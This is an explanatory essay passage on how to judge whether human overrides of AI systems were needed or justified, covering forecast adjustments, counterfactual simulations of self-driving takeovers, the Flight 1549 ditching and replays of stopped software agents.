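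The paper's subtitle, *You May Never Know*, applies to people who learn only from the cases they can check. That probably describes most supervisors, but it makes the subtitle a claim about psychology as well as about missing evidence. Counting flags offers a way out only if the physician knows how common the disease is and how often each kind of machine would raise a false alarm. A hospital that has just installed a new tool for a varied group of patients may not know either.

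In the model, not every override hides the evidence. A physician who performs a biopsy against the machine's advice finds out who was right. The evidence is lost when the physician declines to perform one, whether or not the machine agreed. With a software agent, the evidence appears only if people let the agent act. The overrides discussed here mostly hide the evidence, because people usually override an AI to stop something from happening.

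In the first row of the table, the physician has no inherent mistrust of machines and still keeps overriding a better one. People often attribute repeated overriding to such mistrust, according to *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), an announcement from ESMT Berlin, where both researchers work. De Véricourt and Gurkan also examined the effect of mistrust by letting the physician count each of the machine's mistakes as more than one. Some mistrust can help, since counting each mistake as two would be enough to make the physician in the last row permanently reject the worse machine. But counting each as three would make the physician in the first row permanently reject the better one.

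Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful in practice. Missed cancers often come to light later, when the patient returns with symptoms, so declining a biopsy delays the evidence more often than it destroys it. The model assumes the physician works with the same machine forever, but a software vendor may replace it long before then. The model also treats the physician's and the machine's mistakes as unrelated, but a scan that is hard for one to read may be hard for the other. Finally, it assumes the physician always makes the best choice for the current patient and never acts merely to test the machine. That is usually right for a physician deciding on a biopsy, but an organisation can sometimes let a few low-risk actions go ahead in order to learn from them.

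In the main version of the model, one party is always worth following when the two disagree. An extension covers cases where combining their judgements is best, and the physician must decide whether to act when either signal is positive or only when both are. Learning can also fail in these cases, with the physician wrongly settling on requiring both.

The model is mathematical, so it can't show how often real supervisors get stuck. There is some related evidence that feedback matters. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI and found that most had overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling participants how their decisions turned out. Studies that gave this feedback showed somewhat better joint performance, though this result is tentative. When participants got feedback,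 explanations from the AI were associated with better performance than either party achieved alone. Without feedback, explanations were associated with worse performance. The studies differed in other ways, so feedback may not be the whole cause. But if it is part of the cause, operators who mostly stop actions and never see the results have poor conditions for learning when to stop.

### Forecasts, where both answers can be scored

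When a person overrides a forecast, a reviewer can still check how accurate the original was. Suppose a computer predicts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas next week, and a planner who expects rain changes the figure to 130. The shop sells 110. The computer's forecast was off by 10 and the planner's by 20, so the change made the forecast worse by 10. A reviewer can do this subtraction for every forecast that a planner has changed, because the computer's original figure is still on file and the shop's sales can be seen whether or not the forecast was changed.

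Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Planners' adjustments to computer forecasts typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward ones usually helped, especially large ones. The researchers found little evidence that planners made good use of information the computer lacked, which is the usual reason for letting people adjust forecasts. Planners seemed instead to respond to irrelevant or uninformative cues.

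The pattern was similar when the forecasts came from AI. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied 30 million forecasts for a large European retailer, one for each product, shop and day in 2019. Planners' large upward changes were common but often inaccurate, while their large downward changes were rarer and generally more accurate. On average, the planners' changes did not improve accuracy. Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, a field experiment in retail, found that human changes helped most when the forecast horizon was long and uncertainty was low, and were least likely to help when the horizon was short and uncertainty was high.

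A manager can use results like these to tell planners which kinds of override to avoid. Fildes and colleagues also made the adjusted forecasts more accurate by correcting for the planners' bias. Nobody could calculate such a correction for the operators in the 1,000-action example, because only one of the two outcomes in each comparison is known.

Even a complete record shows only whether an override improved the forecast, not whether it was justified. Raising a forecast for a big promotion is sensible even if the supplier then cancels the promotion at the last minute. Over thousands of forecasts, such bad luck should largely average out.

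Sales forecasts are also harder to judge than they look, because a forecast can affect the sales it predicts. Suppose the computer predicts sales of 100 umbrellas and the planner cuts this to 60. The shop stocks 60, sells them all and turns away another 40 customers. The shop records 60 sales, so the planner's forecast looks perfect and the computer's looks far too high. Unless the data allow for empty shelves, some of the apparent success of downward adjustments could come from unrecorded demand. An upward adjustment that is too high leaves unsold umbrellas on the shelf, so its error isn't hidden in the same way.

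Weather forecasts avoid this problem. Changing a computer's prediction of rain doesn't change the weather, so a reviewer can compare both predictions with what happened. But a safety driver who brakes for a pedestrian changes where the car goes and perhaps what the pedestrian does next. Someone then has to reconstruct what the software would have done, for example by simulation.

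## Simulating what the AI would have done

A counterfactual simulation is a computer reconstruction of what an AI and its surroundings would have done without the override. Developers of self-driving cars have taken the method furthest because the cars continuously record sensor data, engineers can rerun the driving software on the recording, and dangerous moments on the road usually pass within seconds.

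*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) is an early and detailed account of how Waymo, a driverless taxi company, simulates what its cars would have done if a safety driver had not taken over. It covers 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix in 2019 with a safety driver at the wheel, plus 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. It lists every contact between a Waymo car and anything else, including a pedestrian who walked into the side of a stationary car, and every contact that a simulation predicted would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over.

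### From a disengagement to a simulated contact

The engineers start with the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the disengagement. They give the driving software the recorded sensor data and simulate how it would have moved the car. For the published results, they used the software version the car was running at the time. Waymo had since improved its software by studying those same disengagements, so the newest version would have made the 2019 cars look safer than they were. A reviewer of an override also needs the old version, because a takeover may still have been necessary even if a later update made the car stop for that kind of pedestrian.

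Next, the engineers compare the car's simulated path with the recorded positions of the other road users. If the two never overlap, the engineers record no contact. An overlap is only a possible collision, because the other road users were responding to what the car really did.

Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that detects a pedestrian on the sidewalk near a crosswalk and begins to slow down, with another vehicle behind it. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't trying to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed. In the simulation, the software keeps slowing down. The vehicle behind didn't slow in the recording because it had no need to, so it appears to rear-end the simulated car, though a real driver would probably have braked.

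When the paths overlap, the engineers therefore replace the other road user's recorded movements with a model of how people avoid collisions. In the example, when the car ahead slows unexpectedly, the modelled driver brakes or swerves after a delay, within the limits of what a person and a vehicle can do. Waymo calibrated these models on real collisions and near-collisions, with separate versions for trucks, pedestrians and cyclists.

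If the vehicles still touch, the engineers grade the contact by what the car hit, at what speed and at what angle. The grades run from S0, where they expect no injury, to S3, where critical injuries are possible. S1 means at least a 10% chance of a minor injury. The results were as follows:

| Severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | 14 | 16 |
| S1, no airbag expected to deploy | 1 | 8 |
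| S1, airbag deployed or expected to deploy | 3 | 5 |
| S2 or S3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Schwall and colleagues counted two of the 20 actual contacts as simulated because the safety driver had taken over just before the impact and the simulation indicated a somewhat worse collision without the takeover.

Counting only actual contacts would thus have given 20 instead of 47. It would also have missed most of the serious ones, since 13 of the 17 contacts graded S1 were simulated. These figures estimate the size of the distortion described earlier, in which supervision makes an AI look safer than it is.

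The simulations also make it possible to judge individual overrides. Four times, another driver tried to pass a Waymo car on the right while it was slowing to turn right with its signal on. The safety driver took over each time. In each simulation without the takeover, the car turned and the two vehicles collided. If the simulations are accurate, these overrides were needed.

Another verdict depends on a guess about how a stranger would have driven. Late one night, a vehicle came towards a Waymo car in the wrong lane. In the simulation, the Waymo car braked to a full stop and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react and would have stayed on the recorded path. That seems reasonable for someone driving on the wrong side of the road, but if the driver would have swerved at the last moment, the collision would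 not have happened.

### Why 99.9% without contact doesn't mean 99.9% mistakes

In more than 99.9% of disengagements, the simulated Waymo car made no contact. Someone judging only by this outcome could easily conclude that the safety drivers were wrong to take over in all of those cases.

Schwall and colleagues counted every switch out of automated mode as a disengagement, a broader definition than the one in some of California's rules, and they say only a tiny fraction of disengagements were for safety reasons. A safety driver who takes over to park the car for the night isn't predicting a crash, so the absence of a simulated crash doesn't show that the driver was wrong to take over.

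Drivers of ordinary cars also switch off driver-assistance systems mostly for routine reasons. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 such takeovers by 364 drivers. About 60% of them coincided with a turn, a lane change, or a stop at a traffic light or sign.

Safety disengagements could have a very different success rate from the rest. If the 99.9% figure refers to the same miles as the 29 simulated contacts, there must have been at least 29,000 disengagements. Suppose there were exactly 29,000, that 1% of them (290) were for safety, and that all 29 contacts came from this group. Then one safety takeover in ten was needed, which is 20 times the 0.5% threshold used earlier. More than half of the simulated contacts were unlikely to injure anyone, so the right threshold for contacts of every kind would be higher than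 0.5%, but probably still well below 10%. If all 290 situations looked equally dangerous from the driver's seat, the 261 unneeded takeovers were as justified as the 29 needed ones.

The 1% is invented, because Schwall and colleagues don't say how many disengagements were for safety. A developer could replace it with a real number by sorting disengagements by cause before simulating them. *DRARL* (2025), which uses disengagements to improve driving software, does some of this sorting. It analysed 2,843 disengagements from road tests in Beijing and Guangzhou, and rebuilt typical cases in a driving simulator. It separated cases in which the software chose a dangerous action, such as failing to allow for a cyclist rushing through an intersection, from those in which the driver took over for a reason unrelated to the software's choices.

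### Fractional collisions

Waymo's 2020 models of other road users gave only one response to each situation, but real drivers respond differently, and a fraction of a second can determine whether two vehicles touch. If the modelled driver brakes after one second and just avoids the car ahead, the simulation records no contact, even if a third of real drivers would have braked too late. Schwall and colleagues suggested improving the method by assigning probabilities to the possible outcomes.

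Engineers at Nuro, another American developer of self-driving vehicles, have since built such a method. *Fractional Collisions* (Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues, 2025) divides the parties in each conflict into an *initiator*, who does something surprising, and a *responder*, who has to react. Either can be the automated car. The method times the response from the *point of reaction*, the earliest moment at which the responder could have recognised the conflict.

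From that point they simulate the responder many times, with different reaction times and braking strengths, and give each version a probability based on how people behave. For each version that ends in a collision, they calculate the severity. They expect a crash between two vehicles to cause only property damage if it changes a vehicle's speed by less than about 6 mph, and injury above that. They expect injury when a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist at 5 mph or more. To get the probability of injury, they add up the probabilities of the versions that end in injury. Roy-Singh and colleagues call these sums fractional collisions, because a conflict with a 20% chance of injury counts as 0.2 of an injury collision.

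In the main example, a cyclist crosses the stop line at an intersection and a person driving a car has to brake. The point of reaction is the first moment when the cyclist is both past the line and visible to the driver. Adding up the versions gives a 20% chance of a collision with injury, a 30% chance of a collision with only property damage, and a 50% chance of no collision.

Suppose the same figures described what would have followed if a safety driver had left the automated car in control. With two kinds of harm, the rule for intervening becomes

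p₁H₁ + p₂H₂ > C,

where p₁ and H₁ are the probability and size of the injury, and p₂ and H₂ those of the property damage. Let an injury cost 1,000, property damage 50 and a takeover 5. The expected loss from leaving the car alone is 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 50 = 215, or 43 times the cost of taking over. The chance of injury alone is 40 times the 0.5% threshold. Yet half of the simulated versions end without a collision, so a method that ran only one of them could easily have classed the takeover as unneeded.

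An even lower probability of a collision can be enough to justify an override. In another of Nuro's simulations, traffic had stopped for a school bus, so the automated car began to turn right into the road, but it stopped for no good reason after entering the lane. The modelled driver approaching it avoided a collision in 91.5% of versions and had one with injury in the other 8.5%. At the costs above, a safety driver who kept the car moving would have prevented an expected loss of 85 at a cost of 5, even though there would probably have been no collision without the override.

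These percentages are estimates of whether an override was *needed*, but whether it was *justified* depends on what a competent person could have known from the driver's seat.

Hindsight bias could also affect the point of reaction. Nuro's software proposes this point by rules of thumb, and people check it. A checker who knows the cyclist will cross the line may think the danger became obvious half a second earlier than it did. The modelled drivers would then get an extra half second to brake, more of them would avoid the collision, and the override would look less necessary.

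### Testing the predictions on real crashes

Nobody can check the fractional collisions estimated for real overrides, because nobody sees what would have happened if the human had not intervened. Roy-Singh and colleagues therefore tested their method on conflicts between human drivers, where the outcome is known. They replaced the responder's actual reaction with their range of modelled reactions, then compared the total of fractional collisions with the number of real collisions.

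They chose 316 events from two sources. SHRP2 is a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving, and Nexar sells video from dashboard cameras. Some of the Nexar events were hard to reconstruct, and the final comparison covers 250 scenes:

| Scenes | Real collisions | Fractional collisions | Collisions if the responder never braked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 SHRP2 collisions | 17 | 12.60 | 17 |
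| 65 SHRP2 near-collisions | 0 | 4.56 | 17 |
| All SHRP2 scenes | 17 | 17.15 | 34 |
| 131 Nexar collisions | 131 | 72.33 | 131 |
| 37 Nexar near-collisions | 0 | 6.41 | 10 |
| All Nexar scenes | 131 | 78.74 | 141 |

The method in *Fractional Collisions* had an error within 1% in the SHRP2 scenes, but it predicted 40% fewer collisions than occurred in the Nexar scenes. The paper's summary gives the 1% figure without limiting it to the SHRP2 scenes.

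Roy-Singh and colleagues attribute the Nexar shortfall to how they obtained the videos, most of which showed crashes. A driver who crashed was probably slower to react than most people would have been, so a model of typical drivers should predict fewer crashes than such a collection contains. This is a good explanation, but it weakens the SHRP2 result, because the total there also depends on the mix of scenes. From a database of 33 collisions and 497 near-collisions of the relevant kinds, the researchers picked 17 collisions and 65 near-collisions that they judged representative of how drivers respond. If the chosen scenes were typical of the rest, the method would have predicted about 59 collisions for the full set, compared with 33 real ones. The scenes may not have been typical, but the close match on SHRP2 is weaker evidence than it first appears.

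The method also overestimated severity in the SHRP2 scenes, predicting 14 collisions with injury where there were 10. It still did clearly better than assuming that nobody brakes, which doubled the predicted number of SHRP2 collisions. So it is worth modelling people's reactions, but a reviewer should treat 20% as a rough figure. With a threshold of 0.5%, the decision is the same whether the figure is 10% or 30%.

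Nuro also applied the method to 250,000 miles of sensor data from its test vehicles. In six conflicts that the automated car started with another vehicle, the fractional collisions added up to 0.4 with injury and 1.7 with property damage. Other road users started another 376 conflicts, and the modelled humans did better than the automated car in only 13 of these. Many of the 376 would never have occurred on the road, because the recorded traffic doesn't react when the simulated car departs from the recorded route and can therefore appear to cut in aggressively.

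These figures describe how a chosen release of Nuro's software would have handled those miles, which is useful for deciding whether to deploy that release. They don't establish whether the safety drivers' overrides were needed unless the same release was driving at the time.

Nuro's comparison with human drivers also shows how choosing cases by their result can mislead. The engineers put the automated car in the responder's place in 205 of the SHRP2 and Nexar scenes. It had 26 collisions, while the original drivers had 103, about four times as many. But many of these scenes had been chosen because the original driver crashed. Modelled humans in the same scenes had 68 fractional collisions, only 2.6 times as many as the automated car. Likewise, when a safety driver's case is reviewed because it ended in a crash, the fair comparison is with the range of results that competent people would have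 had.

### Simulated traffic in 2026

Both companies' methods begin by replaying recorded traffic, but newer simulators try to make the traffic respond from the start. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested these simulators on 2,636 scenarios in which an automated car departs from its recorded route and the surrounding vehicles have to react. With replayed traffic, an average of 0.98 vehicles per scenario were at fault for hitting the car. The best models of reacting traffic reduced this to about 0.14.

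That is a large improvement, but people had checked that reasonable driving could avoid the conflicts, so even the best models crash too often. A reviewer who relied on them would count too many overrides as necessary. The models also scored much better on the usual test, in which the model controls the automated car as well and can steer all the vehicles away from collisions. TrajTok, which had the lowest collision count in the harder test, had only 0.01 collisions per scenario in the easier one.

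Simulated drivers can also be too good at avoiding collisions. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) copied a simulated scene at a chosen moment, made the leading car brake in the copy, and checked whether the car behind hit it. In a pilot run with a standard driving model, the car behind never did, because the model keeps very large gaps between cars. With that model, every override to prevent a rear-end collision would have looked unnecessary. The simulation became informative only after the paper added drivers ranging from timid to aggressive.

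In June, Waymo (2026) introduced Reference Driver, a model of a careful and competent human that it uses to assess how well its cars avoid crashes. An earlier Waymo model mainly predicted when a person would react, while Reference Driver also simulates how the person's beliefs change as the situation develops and whether the person brakes, swerves or does both. It could also help in judging safety drivers, since whether an override was justified depends on what a competent person would have known. But it models someone who is driving, and a person watching a machine drive may notice different things.

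Another recent development is the *world model*, an AI that generates video or other sensor data showing how a scene would continue after a given action. Older simulators reconstructed the scene from recorded images, and the picture became unreliable when the simulated car strayed too far from the original route, because no camera had recorded the view from there. The Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) announced in February, generates the missing view. Waymo says the model can be used to check, for example, whether a car that yielded could safely have driven on, which is the same kind of counterfactual question that a disengagement raises. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Wayve, a British developer, uses a similar model, GAIA-3, to test "what-if" cases.

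Overrides can bias the world models trained on recordings of them. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that drivers and safety operators resolve most conflicts before they become crashes, so recordings of dangerous situations nearly always end safely. A model trained on these recordings learns to expect safe endings. The researchers, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, took 100 videos of real crashes, stopped them about half a second before impact, and had world models generate the rest. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, produced a crash in 9% and 12% of cases. In the others, a van crossing the car's path might vanish, or the car might brake despite instructions to continue. The researchers' own model, which they had also trained on accident videos, produced a crash in 86% of cases.

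A model could score highly by predicting a crash in every video, so the researchers also used 50 similar videos in which nothing went wrong. The new model produced a false crash in 8% of these and Vista in 2%. A reviewer can use these rates to calculate how much a simulation that ends safely should lower their estimate of the crash risk. Suppose the reviewer initially thinks the car had a 10% chance of crashing without the override. A safe ending from Vista should lower that estimate only to 9.4%, because Vista generates safe endings for almost every video. A safe ending from the new model should lower it to about 1.7%, which is still above a 0.5% threshold.

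The researchers also drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a cart in six trials and had the models choose whether to brake or continue. Once the dummy had started to cross, the new model chose to brake every time, while Vista did so 30% of the time. The researchers defined the correct choice as whatever the safety operator had done. That definition is sensible when a dummy is rolling into the road, but passing this test only shows that a model agrees with a safety operator, which is not enough to justify using it to judge whether safety operators are right.

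### Flagging takeovers without a simulation

Simulating the AI requires its software, which usually only the manufacturer has. An easier approach is to measure signs of danger in the recording, which researchers call surrogate indicators because they stand in for actual crashes. Companies also use them for whole fleets. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, which presents the company's case for European approval of its driver-assistance system, reports surrogate safety rates along with collision rates.

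The best-known indicator is time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 3 seconds. Wang and Zhou used this and other signs to pick out dangerous takeovers from 5,781 that occurred above walking pace. These are some of them:

| Sign | Threshold | Takeovers flagged, out of those with usable data |
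|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision in the 5 seconds after takeover | Under 2 seconds | 142 of 3,662 |
| Hardest braking in the 3 seconds after takeover | Over 5 m/s² | 85 of 5,781 |
| Shortest time to crossing a lane line in the 5 seconds after takeover | Under 1 second | 151 of 3,820 |
| Greatest distance from the lane's centre, from 3 seconds before to 3 seconds after | Over 0.85 metres | 253 of 4,014 |
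| Fastest turn of the steering wheel in the 3 seconds after takeover | Fastest 2% (over about 81° per second) | 116 of 5,781 |

Reviewers then watched the videos of 749 flagged cases. In 43%, the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead, and in 11% another vehicle had suddenly cut in. In 97 of the 323 rapid-closing cases, the vehicle ahead was missing from the car's logged data, appeared there late or didn't match the video, so the assistance system may not have detected it properly. Wang and Zhou could not trace the mismatch to a particular component.

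Most of these signs come from the seconds after the takeover, so they partly measure how the person drove. They flag a driver who panics at a shadow and brakes hard, but miss one who notices a real danger early and slows down gently, although the second override may be better. An organisation that simulated only its flagged takeovers would miss many good overrides of this kind, so it should add a random sample of the rest. A threshold such as "the fastest 2%" also flags the same share of takeovers however safe or dangerous the driving was.

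The indicators are easy to misread as evidence about the takeover itself. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. This does not by itself show that the drivers made things worse, because braking takes time to have an effect, and time to collision can keep falling even when the driver is braking hard enough.

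A car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second. If its driver brakes at 2 m/s² while the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed, the car stops closing after 5 seconds, with 5 metres to spare. Yet the time to collision first falls from 3 seconds to about 2.2. According to a formula that Wang and Zhou derive, the time to collision starts rising only when the braking exceeds the square of the closing speed divided by the gap, which at the start is 100/30, or 3.3 m/s².

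Wang and Zhou acknowledge that their data can't establish what would have happened if the system had stayed on. But they did compare the system with a person, using a model of braking fitted to drivers' behaviour after takeovers. They started the model from the car's actual state one second earlier and calculated how fast the car would be closing on the vehicle ahead, relative to the gap, if a typical person had been driving for that second. The more the real car's rate exceeded this figure, the more likely the driver was to take over in the next quarter of a second. The comparison improved their predictions of takeovers only slightly, but it suggests that drivers tend to step in when the system is braking less than a person would. This is some evidence that the drivers had a reason to act, though the system might still have braked a moment later.

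## What a simulated outcome cannot settle

An override can be justified even if it turns out not to have been needed. Suppose a safety driver brakes for a pedestrian, and engineers simulate the next few seconds without the braking. The simulated car stops by itself, and a manager concludes that the driver was wrong to take over. This doesn't follow, even if the simulator is perfect, because it assumes that an unneeded override is unjustified. It also assumes that the simulation is accurate for this particular event, which is often doubtful.

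### Is the simulation accurate for this event?

Schwall and colleagues at Waymo call their simulations of disengagements "informative, but not definitive" and say that later models of other road users may produce different outcomes. A takeover that looked unneeded in 2020 could look needed when someone reruns the same event with newer models. A reviewer should therefore check which models of road users the engineers used, as well as which driving software.

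Errors in how simulated people behave can bias the judgment of an override in either direction. In some of Nuro's simulations, the automated car got in the way of a cyclist, and the simulated cyclist always kept to the recorded path. Roy-Singh and colleagues found that a slight swerve by the cyclist might have avoided the collision. An error like this makes an override look more necessary than it was, while simulated drivers who keep unusually large gaps have the opposite effect.

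A simulator with no randomness also cannot show how likely a collision was. *A Counterfactual Safety Margin Perspective on the Scoring of Autonomous Vehicles' Riskiness* (Zanardi, Censi and colleagues, 2023) treats a counterfactual as a distribution of possible events, and engineers estimate the probability of a collision by running the scene many times. If nothing in the simulator varies, every run ends the same way, so the estimate can only be 0 or 1. But a driver with a threshold of 0.5% needs to distinguish a risk of 0.1% from a risk of 10%, and a single run will usually end without a collision in both cases.

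The simulations also cover only a few seconds, because people's behaviour becomes hard to predict after that. This is long enough to show whether a car would have hit a pedestrian at a crossing, but it can miss later collisions. Suppose a car has stopped on a railway crossing behind a line of traffic, and the safety driver steers it off the tracks. A ten-second simulation without the takeover would show no collision, even if a train would have reached the crossing after forty seconds.

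Validation doesn't fully solve these problems, because a method can get the total right and still be wrong about individual events. Nuro's method got the SHRP2 total almost right only because its errors in scenes with and without a collision cancelled out. Roy-Singh and colleagues also checked each scene and found that the outcome their method rated most likely was the real one in 91% of the SHRP2 scenes and 51% of the Nexar scenes. But guessing "no collision" every time would have scored 79% on SHRP2, since 65 of its 82 scenes ended without one. A model of typical drivers can be expected to get some scenes wrong, but a reviewer of one override wants to know what the particular driver behind the car would have done.

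It also matters who runs the simulation. Zanardi and colleagues, at ETH Zurich and the insurer Swiss Re, wrote in 2023 that manufacturers did most safety assessments of self-driving cars themselves, with little or no outside evaluation. A manufacturer has an interest in finding that its car would have handled the situation safely. That doesn't mean Waymo or Nuro skewed their results, and Waymo published 29 simulated contacts that no outsider could have discovered. But a driver who loses a job because of a simulation can't check it without the software.

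Zanardi and colleagues suggest a partial way around this for outsiders who want to score a car's riskiness. They simulate a car that doesn't react at all, then one that reacts as well as possible, and treat the two results as limits. The simulation with no reaction is the useful one for judging an override. If the car would have missed the pedestrian without reacting, the override was unnecessary, unless the software would have done something worse than not reacting. Simulating the best possible reaction adds little after a successful override, because the simulated car could always have done whatever the driver did.

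### Unneeded is not the same as unjustified

Even a perfect simulator can give different results for two safety drivers who saw the same danger and braked in the same way, because only one of the cars would have failed to stop without the override. A manager who treats unneeded overrides as unjustified has to praise that car's driver and criticise the other. This is outcome bias based on a simulated result instead of a real one. When even a small risk of a crash justifies braking, most justified overrides turn out to be unneeded, so the manager would criticise most of the drivers who were right to brake.

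The manager could reply that the driver *should have known* the car would stop. That is a much better argument, because it is about the driver's information. But it needs evidence of what the driver could have known, such as what the training covered or how the car had behaved at similar crossings that week, and a simulation of this one event doesn't contain that evidence.

Watching the simulation may make the reviewer's judgement worse. In *The Propensity Effect*, an experiment on judgements of traffic accidents, hindsight bias more than doubled when people saw computer animations instead of text and diagrams. Roese and Vohs warn that new ways of visualising data may strengthen the bias, but add that considering alternative explanations for an outcome can weaken it. The experiment used animations of accidents, so we can only guess whether an animation of a car stopping safely has the same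 effect. If it does, reviewers should probably watch several simulated versions, including some that end in a collision.

### US Airways Flight 1549

The best-known case of this problem comes from aviation, and it is hard to judge because the rejected option might have worked. On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 hit a flock of Canada geese soon after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. No one overrode an AI, but the captain decided against gliding to a runway, and investigators later simulated that option.

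The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, ran the tests at an Airbus training centre in Toulouse. The simulator reproduced the wind, the temperature, the aircraft's weight and its path up to the loss of thrust. After discarding five runs for poor data or malfunctions, the NTSB had 15 in which the pilot turned towards an airport immediately, and one in which the pilot waited first:

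| Attempted landing | When the pilot turned | Runs | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | At once | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | At once | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro, runway 19 | At once | 2 | 1 |
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | After 35 seconds | 1 | 0 |

Seven of the 15 immediate turns that pilots simulated failed, and a failure over New York could have killed people on the ground as well as those on board. CBS News, citing a Wall Street Journal story, reported that pilots in the simulators had repeatedly managed to turn round and land at LaGuardia. Someone who heard only that could easily think the captain had ditched an airliner unnecessarily.

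The immediate turns were also unrealistic because the simulator pilots began them with knowledge that the captain didn't have. In the real flight, the captain took control about 12 seconds after the bird strike and called for the double engine failure checklist 5 seconds later. The first officer then spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight the engines. This could not have worked, since the engines were still burning fuel and the damage was mechanical, but no instrument showed this. The NTSB added the 35-second delay to allow time to recognise how much thrust was gone and decide what to do.

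The delay accounts for the time the captain needed to decide, but not for what the simulator pilots already knew. The NTSB says that they were "fully briefed" on the manoeuvre. The pilot in the delayed run waited 35 seconds but already knew what the test was and which runway to aim for. The captain had to choose among several runways and a river without knowing whether the engines would recover. He told investigators that a turn to LaGuardia would have been "an irrevocable choice, eliminating all other options." A direct return also meant crossing Manhattan, where falling short would have put people in danger, a risk that was absent in the simulator.

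How long the delay should be is uncertain, and it affects whether the aircraft could have reached a runway. *Flight Trajectory Planning for Fixed-Wing Aircraft in Loss of Thrust Emergencies (2017)* used the flight recorder's data to calculate whether a runway was within reach at four-second intervals after a pilot said "birds". If the aircraft glided 17.25 feet forward for every foot of height it lost, it could have reached LaGuardia for up to 28 seconds. If it glided 19 feet, to allow for some remaining thrust from the left engine, it could have done so for up to 36 seconds. With a 35-second delay, this small change in the assumed glide ratio determines whether the river landing was necessary. The study concludes that the crew could have avoided the river if they had been given this information during the emergency. Because they didn't have it, the finding supports better instruments but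 is weak evidence against the captain's decision.

The NTSB concluded that ditching gave the best chance that the accident would be survivable. That seems right, but the single delayed run is weak evidence for it, since one attempt would fail half the time even if half of all delayed returns succeeded. The stronger reason is that the aircraft loses height while the pilot waits, and almost half of the pilots who turned back without waiting also failed.

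The good outcome can also make landing on the river look safer than it was. In 12 usable simulator runs, pilots tried to touch down on water at a descent angle of 0.5 degrees, in line with the standard for certifying the aircraft's structure. In 11 of them, the angle was between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees, and on the real flight it was 3.4. Only an Airbus test pilot, using a special technique, did better.

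MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) quotes a filing in which Airbus called a return to runway 13 "technically feasible" but said the river landing still seemed the most appropriate decision. These statements are consistent because the first concerns whether the river landing was needed and the second whether it was justified.

### Replaying an AI agent

Reviewers can restart a software agent itself from the moment in question, which they could not do with the pilots of Flight 1549. If the system saved the agent's files and conversation just before an operator stopped it, reviewers can restore them, leave out the stop and let the agent carry on. They can repeat this replay hundreds of times.

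Evaluators need to repeat a simulation because language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same agent can continue differently from the same state. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single sample of a model's reasoning is not enough to understand what caused its decision, so they generate many continuations from chosen points.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) indicates how much one replay can mislead. The agents in the study did office work for a simulated online shop, such as issuing refunds and cancelling orders. For each of 143 recorded runs, Canale and Soulis restored an early state five times, each time having the agent repeat its original action and then continue. They kept a failed run only if at most one of the five continuations succeeded, and a successful run only if at least four did. They dropped 40 runs. In more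 than a quarter of the runs, the recorded outcome therefore depended noticeably on luck, and a reviewer who replayed one of them once might have seen either result.

Canale and Soulis repeat the original action as a *paired placebo* and compare the results with continuations after a corrected action. A review of an override needs a similar pair, one set of continuations with the override and one without. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) uses such pairs to distinguish a *rescue*, where intervening turns a failure into a success, from a *harm*, where it does the reverse.

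*Teaching a Tree to Recover (2026)* applies the idea to a robot that moves among pedestrians in simulation. It reruns each episode without the supervisor's intervention. The intervention counts as needed if the robot now fails or arrives clearly later, and as unnecessary if it arrives at about the same time. The system drops a rule for intervening once ten of the rule's interventions have proved unnecessary or harmful and at most one has proved needed. This requires more evidence than a single replay, but whether it requires enough depends on how bad a harm is compared with a stop. With the figures used earlier, 5 for a stop and 1,000 for a harm, it would be a serious mistake to drop a rule that produced ten unnecessary stops and one needed one.

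Replay is still much better than reading the agent's log to find the error. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) had AI judges read the logs of failed coding runs and mark the first mistake. They then restarted the agent from just before and just after each marked step and compared how often it succeeded. At 64 of the 95 steps tested, the agent's success rate did not fall. A human annotator did little better, with no fall at 5 of 10 steps. With only about 16 continuations from each restart point, the tests could have missed small falls, but many of the marked mistakes were probably harmless. A reviewer who condemns an operator for not stopping an agent at "the obvious error" may also be blaming a harmless step.

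Finding the decisive step afterwards is a different skill from noticing it in time. Canale and Soulis had AI models repair runs they knew had failed, and also supervise runs live without knowing how the runs would end. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repair but the weakest of the five live supervisors. On the same runs, it scored 14.5 points lower when supervising live than when repairing afterwards. Human reviewers may differ, but the result is a reason not to assume that an operator could have seen what a reviewer can.

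### How many clean replays are enough?
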